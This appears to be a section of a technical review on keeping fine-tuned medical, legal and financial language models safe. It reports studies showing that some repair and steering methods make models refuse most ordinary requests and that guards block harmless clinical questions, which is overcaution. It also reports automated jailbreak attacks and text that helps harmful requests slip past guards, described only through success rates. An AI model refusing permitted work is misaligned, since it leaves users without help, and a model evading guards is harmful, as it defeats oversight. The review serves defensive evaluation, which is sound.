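### Repair without retraining in medicine, law and finance

The widest test of a repair on domain models comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Their method, SPECTRA, takes a refusal direction from the starting model and builds it into the tuned model's weights:

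1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the starting model and subtract the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The team calculates this difference at many points in the network and keeps the one that best switches refusal on and off, called *r*.
2. Run harmful prompts through the tuned model and find the few output directions that are most active in one of its layers. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of an output lying in those directions.
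3. Change the weights of that layer so that an output *h* becomes

$$h' = h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The term in brackets should be large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones, so the layer pushes the model towards refusal mainly when needed. Because the calculation is part of the weights, the model needs no extra software when it runs.

The team tested five published models tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. The attack automatically searches for text that defeats refusals. The general requests come from AdvBench and the medical requests from Han and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate requests for the other two fields, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand.

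| Tuned model | General requests, no attack | General requests, with attack | Requests from the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

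The first column shows why general and domain safety need separate tests. Before the repair, all three Llama models refused every plain general request but answered 8% to 29% of harmful requests in their own fields. SPECTRA reduced domain attack success in every model, even though it used no domain data. But the financial Llama's answers fell only from 12 to 10 out of 142 requests, which is no real evidence of improvement. The results for Gemma were much stronger. The comparison doesn't include the models from before domain tuning, so it can't show how much of the lost safety the repair restored.

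The models mostly kept their skills. Medical exam scores did not change, and scores on legal and financial tests moved by about 3 points or less. The Gemma model fine-tuned on finance lost 5 points on a general reading test. SPECTRA also requires calibration, because each model needed its own settings.

Chhabra and colleagues also measured false refusals on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA changed the rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. SafeMERGE, the method behind the best result in the clinical case, raised it by 11 to 19 points. That increase would be a serious problem in a hospital, but a rival team ran the method here and may have calibrated it differently. Two run-time steering methods raised the rate by averages of 62 and 94 points, so those models refused most or nearly all ordinary requests. Alpaca contains few questions about overdoses or stab wounds, so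 even SPECTRA might cause more false refusals in a hospital than it did in this test.

The experiments suggest that fine-tuning does more than override refusals at the end of the network. In the medical Llama, the refusal signal was about a quarter weaker by a middle layer, and almost all of that loss came from earlier layers. Repairs to the tuned model also worked better with a direction from the starting model than with the tuned model's own. In a preliminary version of the method, the starting model's direction cut the automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the tuned model's direction cut it only to 25%. A hospital should therefore keep a copy of the exact starting model, because the best repairs may depend on it.

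### Which remedies have evidence from domain models

| Remedy | Data behind the evidence | Effect on refusals tested on domain models? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for training examples | Alpaca and Dolly | No |
| SAFE-DRIFT | Medical questions, code, dialogue and general instructions | No, other behaviours only |
| Mixing safety examples into the tuning data | Alpaca and chat summaries | No |
| ASAM, and LoRA compared with full fine-tuning | Alpaca and Dolly | No |
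| 10 to 50 safety examples after tuning | Alpaca | No |
| SafeGrad and unlearning | Legal data, maths and code | Yes, law |
| Task Arithmetic | Medical and legal data, maths and code | Yes, medicine and law |
| RESTA and SafeMerge | Medical consultations | Yes, medicine |
| Weight repair with run-time steering | Loan decisions | Yes, finance |
| SPECTRA | Published medical, legal and financial models | Yes, all three fields |

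Han and colleagues' training on medical refusals partly fills one gap, but it added refusals to models that probably had none to keep.

A hospital that tunes a hosted model through a provider's service usually controls only the data and a few settings. It can remove personal details, avoid large blocks of uniform examples and mix in refusals, but it can't merge weights or apply SPECTRA. The most practical remedies for such a hospital lack evidence from clinical data, so it has to test them itself.

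These experiments judged written answers, and none gave the repaired model tools. A hospital that repairs its assistant's weights should therefore rerun the tool tests as well as the chat tests, including orders with a missing dose. There is evidence supporting PING, the method of choosing an agent's opening words, from web and coding agents.

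## Adapting a guard to a medical, legal or financial setting

Even a well-repaired assistant complies with some harmful requests, so the hospital also depends on its guards. It can adapt a guard by fine-tuning it or by giving it a written policy. Fine-tuning has produced better published scores, but mostly on tests that the guards' developers built.

### What general guards miss

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Hiding large haircuts makes risky assets look safer than they are, which can amount to fraud. A guard trained on public chat has probably seen the word mainly in talk about hair, and the request mentions no weapon, drug or insult. In a medical example, the user wants to give an intravenous nutrition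 solution as an enema, which could injure the patient even though it sounds like routine nursing.

General guards miss far more on some tests than on others. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on rules from more than 150 published policies in eight fields. The financial rules come from bodies such as the US Treasury, and the legal ones from bar associations and courts. GPT-4o extracted the rules, and models with little or no safety training wrote requests that broke them. The researchers then prompted a model to turn each harmful request into a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows results for some of the guards.

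| Guard | Finance: F1 | Finance: recall | Law: F1 | Law: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 86.0% | 80.2 | 74.3% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5 | 77.1% | 76.4 | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 85.9 | 75.6% | 71.0 | 55.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 60.6% | 56.6 | 65.8% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 16.6 | 9.1% | 8.9 | 4.8% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.6 | 0.3% |

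About half of the test items are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than that in both fields, and judging by its figures, roughly half of its alarms on legal rules were wrong. But Granite Guardian, a general guard, did very well on finance, so a bank should try several general guards before paying to train a finance guard.

A test of guards should also include text designed to mislead them. Kang and colleagues added such text to harmful items that five of the strongest guards had all caught. On the financial items, WildGuard then missed 3.6% and a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 84.2%.

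Newer guards aren't reliably better. On the financial rules, the first four generations of Llama Guard scored 23.7, 64.6, 49.6 and 58.5 (the third score is for the larger of that generation's two models). On a 2026 test of Chinese financial compliance, Alibaba's more recent Qwen3Guard scored only 35.5 on users' queries, even in its strict setting.

*Poly-Guard*'s items are synthetic, whereas *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) used attacks by people, some with a background in finance, on working question-answering systems. Four general guards caught only 7% to 22% of 5,898 unsafe inputs and 1% to 12% of unsafe outputs. Many of these misses occurred because the paper's list of violations includes investment advice and questions unrelated to finance, which general guards aren't designed to block. But the guards also performed poorly on familiar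 harms such as violence, weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 34 on these harms, compared with a reported 94 on its developer's own test.

Medicine is a counterexample. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses. Three small open guards blocked about 95% to 99% of them (the paper's counts and percentages differ slightly), while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. General guards already screen for poisoning, even when the request uses clinical language. The three open guards also blocked 4% to 7% of 1,000 harmless medical exam questions in the main results, though the appendix gives different figures. For example, Llama Guard 3 blocked a question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in palliative care.

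A general guard may catch someone trying to poison a patient and still allow a prescription that is unsafe for the particular patient receiving it. *MedGuardBench* (2026) argues that existing guards judge content without considering the person it affects. A penicillin order, for example, is routine for most patients but dangerous for one who is allergic. The paper presents a guard trained to check each prescription against a structured patient profile across 17 risk categories. A hospital's output guard needs the same kind of information, because knowing medical vocabulary doesn't tell it which patients have allergies.

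### How to build a domain guard

Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, built a guard for Chinese financial regulation at Alibaba Cloud. Their work and ExpGuard, which covers finance, medicine and law, went through much the same steps:

1. Define the violations. Choi and colleagues started from vocabulary. They collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories and removed people, places and companies. GPT-4o then picked out terms that could feature in a harmful request, and three people voted on those, which left 2,646. Dou and colleagues started from regulations. A language model extracted prohibited behaviours from 3,120 documents, and software grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts then resolved overlaps and added violations that the software had missed. The result was 11 categories, such as lending fraud and foreign-exchange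 violations, with 35 subcategories. Starting from regulations suits a regulated firm better, because compliance staff can trace the categories back to actual rules.

2. Write harmful requests. For each ExpGuard term, GPT-4o read the Wikipedia summary and wrote both short and long requests. For FinGuard, a model wrote about three requests for each of 4,722 keywords, then disguised them in various ways, since real users may not state their intentions openly. In one test query, a user wants to weaken risk checks for chosen business partners while insisting that nobody is trying to bypass compliance.

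3. Write a harmless twin for each request. FinGuard's model kept the wording similar and reversed the purpose, so "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without such pairs, a guard can learn to flag the word "fabricate" itself. Tests need them too. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), which deals with fast screening for clinical agents, warns that scores can look too good when the unsafe prompts are shorter or contain openly malicious words.

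4. Collect answers. An output guard has to learn from bad answers as well as good ones. Choi and colleagues got theirs from an older Mistral model that complies readily, and used Gemma 3 to write refusals. Dou and colleagues collected about 1.46 million answers, some from models whose safety training had been removed.

5. Label the data. For ExpGuard, three models from different companies explained their reasoning and chose one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the domain items. FinGuard's answers got their labels from a vote among several Qwen models, which the team checked against only 50 human labels. Models from one family may share the same mistakes, so ExpGuard's mixture is probably safer.

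6. Have experts check the labels, starting with the test set. Three financial experts independently labelled 1,050 pairs of queries and answers for FinGuard's test, and at first agreed on 86.9%. After discussion they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs. Financial compliance evidently leaves room for honest disagreement, so a hospital should also expect its clinicians to disagree about some orders.

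7. Train the guard, with attention to hard examples. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe a method from Apple. A small model learns from all the data, and the team measures its error on each example. They drop the worst 20% as likely outliers or mistakes, then keep those of the remaining examples with above-average error. A larger model learns from this selection and writes new examples for the guard. When the team rewarded that larger model simply for producing difficult examples, it began writing ones that contradicted their own labels. Somebody therefore needs to read a sample of whatever the machine produces.

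8. Test on general harm as well. A bank's guard still has to recognise threats and talk of suicide.

### ExpGuard's results

ExpGuard's dataset has 58,928 samples, 56,653 for training and 2,275 for testing. About a third of the training samples concern finance, medicine or law. The rest are general samples from human-written safety datasets and real chatbot conversations. The guard has 7 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores on the domain test.

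| Guard | Financial prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version (Nvidia) | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 |

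Choi and colleagues emphasise the lead over WildGuard, which is 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on responses. WildGuard was the best of the older guards on prompts but not on responses, where the lead over Aegis Guard is 5.5 points.

The team retrained the guard several times, leaving out one kind of data at a time, to see what each contributed. In the next table, "General" is the average F1 on public safety benchmarks.

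| Training data | Domain prompts | Domain responses | General prompts | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| No domain data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| No real conversations | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| No human-written data | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

Domain data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts, since without it the lead is less than a point. On responses, domain data adds only 0.7 points, and a version trained without financial, medical or legal data still beats WildGuard by 14.6 points. Something other than domain knowledge must explain most of that gap. One possibility is that the training and test responses came from the same models, which would let a guard do well partly by telling Mistral's compliant answers from Gemma's refusals.

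Removing the human-written data lowered scores on both kinds of general-harm test by more than 4 points and left the domain scores almost unchanged. An organisation that trains a guard only on its own rules would probably see good results on its own test and not notice that the guard had become worse at detecting general harm.

The prompt scores also need some caution because the training and test prompts came from one pipeline, in which GPT-4o wrote the harmful domain requests from the same instructions. ExpGuard may have learned how GPT-4o phrases harmful requests, an opportunity the other guards did not have. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not capture the variety of live queries.

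Co-authors with banking experience checked the labels on the financial test items, but no doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal ones, so a hospital has less reason than a bank to trust its column. The co-authors' agreement with the models' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. However, they were correcting existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. Some labels are also debatable. One example labelled "harmful" asks how to profit from arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to win whatever happens), although the paper notes that this isn't always illegal.

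ExpGuard was only slightly better than WildGuard at spotting domain-specific requests rewritten to evade detection. With 270 such requests added to its training data, it beat all the other guards in the comparison. A hospital could plausibly collect that many from its own staff.

### FinGuard's results

Dou and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, on about 496,000 labelled examples. They then had the model practise against itself. In one role it writes a query that is supposed to be safe or unsafe, and in the other it classifies that query several times. The writer's reward is

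$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *s* is the share of classifications that match the intended label and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away. The reward is highest when the guard is right half the time, so the writer learns to produce borderline cases. The team discards a query if the guard is always right, because it is too easy, or always wrong, because the label itself may be a mistake. This should limit the problem that Apple's team ran into, though it can't catch every wrong label.

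The table gives F1 on FinGuard's expert-labelled test of 1,020 pairs. The general models received the same prompt as FinGuard, including the definition of each risk. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe items.

| Model | Queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| FinGuard before self-play | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untuned | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1, untuned | 74.3 | 64.1 |
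| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B, a multilingual guard | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The improvement from Qwen3-8B to FinGuard shows how much a small model can gain from training. On queries, though, only the finished FinGuard beats the F1 of 84.4 that a guard would get by flagging every query, since 73% of them are unsafe. The response scores are more impressive, because 31% of responses are unsafe and flagging them all would give an F1 of only 47.2. In a real bank nearly all queries are lawful, so how many lawful queries FinGuard would block matters more than its F1 on this test.

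A safe query got an unsafe answer in about 30 of the 1,020 pairs (2.9%), or roughly one in nine of the safe queries. An input guard can't prevent these failures, because the queries themselves are safe. Some of the answers came from models without safety training, so an assistant with that training would probably fail less often. Unsafe queries got safe answers far more often, in 44.9% of pairs.

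The training didn't damage FinGuard's general safety performance. Across eight public benchmarks, its average F1 was 81.0 on queries and 82.4 on responses, compared with 79.2 and 79.6 for Qwen3-8B. It did better than Llama Guard 3 (75.6 and 71.7) but worse than Qwen3Guard in its strict setting (86.8 and 85.9), so a bank could reasonably run both FinGuard and a general guard. FinGuard started as a model with no guard training, so its results are only weak evidence about tuning an existing guard further, which can destroy the guard's ability to tell safe from unsafe.

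FinGuard covers one country's rules, in Chinese, as they stood when the team collected them. To see if it could learn new rules, the team took ten policy documents from other sources and ran more self-play on them, without any human-labelled examples. On 100 queries that experts wrote to violate those policies, F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6, equivalent to catching 88 of them instead of 52. The test contained no harmless queries, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100, and we can't tell how many ordinary customers the updated guard would block.

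### Giving an untuned guard the written policy

A bank that changes its rules every month may prefer to put the current policy in the guard's prompt.

Adding new categories to a guard's prompt works badly when the guard learned one fixed list of categories. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* added its financial categories to the prompts of the four guards it tested. Llama Guard 3's recall on unsafe inputs rose from 22% to 23%, while its false alarm rate on 649 ordinary business queries rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. ShieldGemma's recall rose from 10% to 35%, but it then blocked 32.8% of the ordinary queries.

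More recent guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are meant to follow whatever policy they receive. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each rule stands alone. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a ban that doesn't apply in an emergency. The hardest level rewrites the rules in the terms of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety. The table shows how often each model named all the broken rules and no others.

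| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

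This standard is strict because the average conversation breaks about six rules, and a guard that finds only five of them fails, even though it would still have blocked the conversation. These figures therefore understate how well the guards would stop violations. They are a fairer measure for a compliance officer who needs to know which rules were broken.

The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is the most relevant result for a hospital, because hospital rules have many exceptions. For example, a drug may be forbidden in pregnancy unless a specialist approves it, and a high opioid dose may be normal in palliative care. Checking one rule at a time restores most of the lost performance, but it takes about 29 checks per conversation at the middle level instead of one, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

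A guard may also react to a conversation without applying the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the guard's verdict changed to safe. DynaGuard 8B, a guard trained specifically to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. An ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. If a hospital's guard behaved like this, staff could remove a rule and find the guard still enforcing it.

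Reasoning helps but is slow, taking that Qwen model more than eight seconds per item on average. LPG does most of its reasoning in internal activations instead of written words, and takes about 0.75 seconds. Its average F1 on two policy tests was 77.9, compared with 68.2 for DynaGuard 8B. Nearly all of that lead came from one test, which resembled LPG's training data. On the other, which included reordered and deleted rules, LPG scored 58.8 and DynaGuard scored 56.6.

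Later systems have better reported results. The 4-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) judges 89.3% of cases correctly on one test of user-written policies, but only 71.8% on an older test, DynaBench. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first picks the relevant policy from an editable tree, with branches for subjects such as privacy and legal compliance, then applies it. It classified 93.7% of 7,033 cases correctly, and the two steps together took about a quarter of a second. This design seems sensible for long policies because the guard doesn't have to read all the rules. For agents, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces a small guard that compares a record of the agent's actions with a written policy. None of these results come from tests on a hospital's own rules.

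### When to train and when to supply a policy

The closest thing to a direct comparison is FinGuard's test, where GPT-5.1 and the large Qwen model were given the written risk definitions but still scored below FinGuard, a trained model with 8 billion parameters. FinGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test data. The general models were also not set up to check one rule at a time, and newer models may do better. Still, the 21-point gap on responses is probably too large to be explained by FinGuard's familiarity with the data alone.

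Training a guard makes most sense when the rules are stable, the language is specialised and the volume is high, as at a bank that screens millions of messages for money laundering. The bank can spread the cost of expert labelling over many messages, and a small guard on its own servers is cheap to run and keeps customer data inside the bank. But the bank has to maintain the training pipeline, since each change in regulation may require new examples, retraining and retesting.

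A written policy is the better starting point when an organisation has few labelled examples or its rules change often. For example, a law firm that needs to forbid any discussion of a particular client from tomorrow can add the rule today, test it on a few dozen messages and remove it when the case ends. The policy should be short, with each exception next to the rule it modifies. The firm should also repeat the deletion test from *LPG* on its own rules to confirm that editing them changes the guard's verdicts.

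The two approaches can work together. A hospital could begin with a policy-reading guard and have clinicians correct its verdicts. Once it has several thousand corrections, it could train a second guard on them and keep the policy-reading one for new rules and for cases near the alarm threshold, which the team sets during testing before release.

Some checks don't need a language model. Ordinary software can compare a dose with the permitted range, or the name on an order with the name on the open record, and give the same answer every time. A hospital should use such checks wherever it can state the rule exactly. The guard can then handle the remaining cases, such as a message that reassures a patient whose symptoms are urgent.

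## When fine-tuning breaks a guard

ExpGuard and FinGuard both started as general language models, so their results are little evidence about what happens when an organisation trains a working guard further, as a hospital would if it retrained Llama Guard on its own messages. In May 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported that harmless training data can destroy a guard completely. Their experiment is small and has serious flaws, and nobody appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The equivalent finding for chat models has better support, since *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a replication in Mistral models by Fraser and colleagues.

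### Three guards trained on Alpaca

The team fine-tuned three guards: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion weights), Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard (7 billion). They trained each one on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca for three passes, or about 190 updates, using LoRA with the original weights compressed to 4 bits each.

The researchers sent each guard 20 harmful prompts before and after training and searched the output for set phrases. They counted an output as a refusal if the guard declined, as compliance if it gave harmful content, and as ambiguous otherwise. The table also includes a training run with FW-SSR, their remedy.

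| Guard | Version | Refused | Complied | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Before tuning | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| | After tuning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| WildGuard | Before tuning | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| | After tuning | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Before tuning | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| | After tuning | 15% | 10% | 75% |
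| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 25% | 10% | 65% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning degraded all three guards and left Granite Guardian producing only incoherent text. But Llama Guard refused more often after tuning, which doesn't fit the conclusion that all three degraded.

### The concentration hypothesis

At each layer, a guard turns a prompt into a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a working guard, harmful and harmless prompts should land in different regions. Hossain and colleagues propose that a guard stores this distinction in a few directions, because it only has to classify prompts. Training on unrelated data doesn't reward the guard for preserving those directions, so even a small change could erase the distinction. They call this the specialisation hypothesis.

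To find the directions, they built a probe set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Without repeats, there were 38 harmful prompts, on subjects such as hacking and drug synthesis, and 20 harmless factual questions. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and picked the 32 directions in which these varied most. They gave extra weight to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation to ensure it ranked first.

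The separation score, which the paper calls the Fisher score, measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_h-\mu_b\rVert}{\sigma_h+\sigma_b}$$

Here μ<sub>h</sub> and μ<sub>b</sub> are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and σ<sub>h</sub> and σ<sub>b</sub> are the average spreads within each group. A score of zero means the two averages coincide. Before tuning, Granite Guardian's averages were 12.19 apart and its score was 0.68, so the two spreads added up to about 18.

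CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures whether the prompts keep the same arrangement after training. For each version of the guard, one makes a table of how similar every prompt's activations are to every other prompt's. If *K* is the tuned guard's table and *K₀* is the starting guard's, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,K_0)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(K_0,K_0)}}$$

To calculate HSIC, one centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products (ignoring a constant factor that cancels out in CKA). CKA is 1 if the points keep the same arrangement, even if they have all rotated together or moved apart by the same factor.

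The team also measured how far the activations moved along the 32 directions (the activation shift) and what share of their total movement this was. The table gives final-layer values. The last three columns compare each tuned guard with its starting version.

| Guard | Version | Separation score | Distance between averages | CKA | Activation shift | Share of movement in the 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
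| Granite Guardian | Before tuning | 0.68 | 12.19 | – | – | – |
| | After tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.64 | 77% |
| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 0.55 | 11.36 | 0.98 | 30.44 | 56% |
| WildGuard | Before tuning | 0.97 | 11.03 | – | – | – |
| | After tuning | 1.01 | 7.94 | 0.83 | 17.21 | 65% |
| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 1.08 | 8.64 | 0.86 | 17.17 | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Before tuning | 0.62 | 12.34 | – | – | – |
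| | After tuning | 0.47 | 9.97 | 0.83 | 45.99 | 51% |
| | Tuned with FW-SSR | 0.54 | 11.25 | 0.83 | 38.00 | 44% |

Granite Guardian fits the hypothesis well. Its separation and refusals disappeared together and largely returned together, and 77% of the movement was in the 32 directions. Hossain and colleagues infer that separation and CKA predict a guard's behaviour better than the size of the shift does, but the other guards don't support this. WildGuard's separation score rose while its refusals fell, and Llama Guard's score fell while its refusals rose.

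The study also didn't measure how concentrated the distinction was before training, so it can't show that concentration made a guard fragile. Moreover, 32 is not a small number of directions for a probe set with only 58 different prompts, and they probably capture much of what distinguishes those prompts, including subject and phrasing. For example, a question about a historical fact differs from a request for ransomware in many ways besides safety.

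The paper argues that guards are more fragile than chat models because Granite Guardian's 85-point drop exceeds the 55 points the paper attributes to Qi and colleagues. But chat models can do almost as badly, since attack success rose by 69 points when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples.

### How FW-SSR works

FW-SSR stands for Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the guard's activations on the probe prompts move away from their starting values:

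$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert \hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell-h_{\ell,0})\right\rVert^2$$

For layer ℓ, *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the current activation on a probe prompt and *h<sub>ℓ,0</sub>* is the starting guard's activation on the same prompt. Multiplying by *U<sub>ℓ</sub>* keeps only the movement along the 32 directions. The ⊙ operation gives each direction's movement its own weight from *F̂<sub>ℓ</sub>*, and λ sets the overall strength. Training uses the average penalty over a batch of probe prompts.

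The weight of direction *j* depends on the average squared activation along it:

$$F_j=\text{average of }(U_jh)^2,\qquad \hat F_j=\frac{32\,F_j}{\sum_i F_i}$$

With two directions instead of 32, average squares of 3 and 1 would give weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The penalty squares the weighted movement, so the same movement would add nine times as much to the penalty in the first direction as in the second. The method starts with equal weights and updates them every 50 steps.

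The formula contains only the size of the activations, so despite its name it isn't Fisher information in the usual sense, which measures how strongly a model's answers respond to changes. The guard's verdict may not depend on a direction even when the activations along it are large.

The strength λ is meant to rise when the training task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. Every 20 steps, the method calculates *s*, the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is +1 if they agree fully and −1 if they conflict fully. Within fixed limits, the update rules combine to

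$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,(1-0.025\,s)$$

so λ can change by at most 2.5% at a time. About 190 updates leave room for nine adjustments, which could move λ from its starting value of 0.1 to somewhere between 0.08 and 0.125. The adaptive part therefore probably did very little here. The paper includes no run with a constant λ or equal weights, so nobody can tell which parts of the method matter.

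With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 harmful prompts. A larger test of WildGuard used harmful requests from four standard benchmarks. The attack success rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary tuning and 3.6% after tuning with FW-SSR. These percentages are consistent with 36, 67 and 14 successes out of 392 requests. The changes are too large to be explained by the choice of requests, and they go in the same direction on all four benchmarks.

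It is still hard to attribute this improvement to the penalty. FW-SSR directly penalises the activation shift, yet WildGuard's shift was almost the same with it (17.17) as without it (17.21). Perhaps the compression to 4 bits caused most of the measured shift, in which case training could not easily have undone it. The paper's explanation is that FW-SSR sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, but the separation scores it cites as evidence (0.118 rising to 0.153) don't match those in its main results (1.01 rising to 1.08).

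### Did the experiment test the guards as guards?

A hospital retraining a guard would normally use messages paired with verdicts. Alpaca instead pairs instructions, such as a request for a recipe, with helpful answers, so it trains a classifier to behave like a chatbot. A guard that then stops giving proper verdicts is behaving as it was trained to. Alpaca also isn't data from a particular field, although the paper presents the training as realistic domain adaptation.

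The scoring has a similar problem because it looks for refusal phrases. Llama Guard should label a harmful request "unsafe" and add a category code, and that output contains no refusal phrase. It therefore "refused" only 5% of harmful prompts before any tuning, and 90% of its outputs were scored as ambiguous, though many of these may have been correct verdicts. The paper treats a guard with 100% ambiguous outputs as incoherent, but a perfect Llama Guard would get the same score. Granite Guardian's 85% refusal rate suggests that it was answering as a chatbot even before tuning.

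The larger WildGuard test doesn't solve this. Llama Guard 3 was the judge, and it apparently judged the text that WildGuard wrote in response to each request. That measures whether a guard produces harmful text, but a hospital needs to know whether it flags harmful requests. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that Llama Guard may write unsafe text when used as a chat model, mainly because they hadn't given it safety training for chat. Alpaca tuning could make unsafe text more common without affecting the guard's verdicts.

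A lower attack success rate doesn't prove that FW-SSR made WildGuard a better guard. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of tuned models whose incoherent outputs received unreliable safety judgments. In the 20-prompt test, 80% of WildGuard's outputs with FW-SSR were ambiguous. The FW-SSR study also doesn't report false alarms or performance on any domain task, so it has no numbers to support its claim that FW-SSR preserves a guard's usefulness.

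### What 20 prompts can show

An exact 95% interval excludes any true rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. If a guard's true refusal rate is *p*, the chance that it refuses none of 20 prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. This falls to 2.5% when *p* is 16.8%, so the interval for 0 of 20 runs from 0% to about 17%. The same method gives the other intervals.

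| Guard | Refusals before | 95% interval | Refusals after | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 62–97% | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 15–59% | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 of 20 | 0–25% | 3 of 20 | 3–38% |

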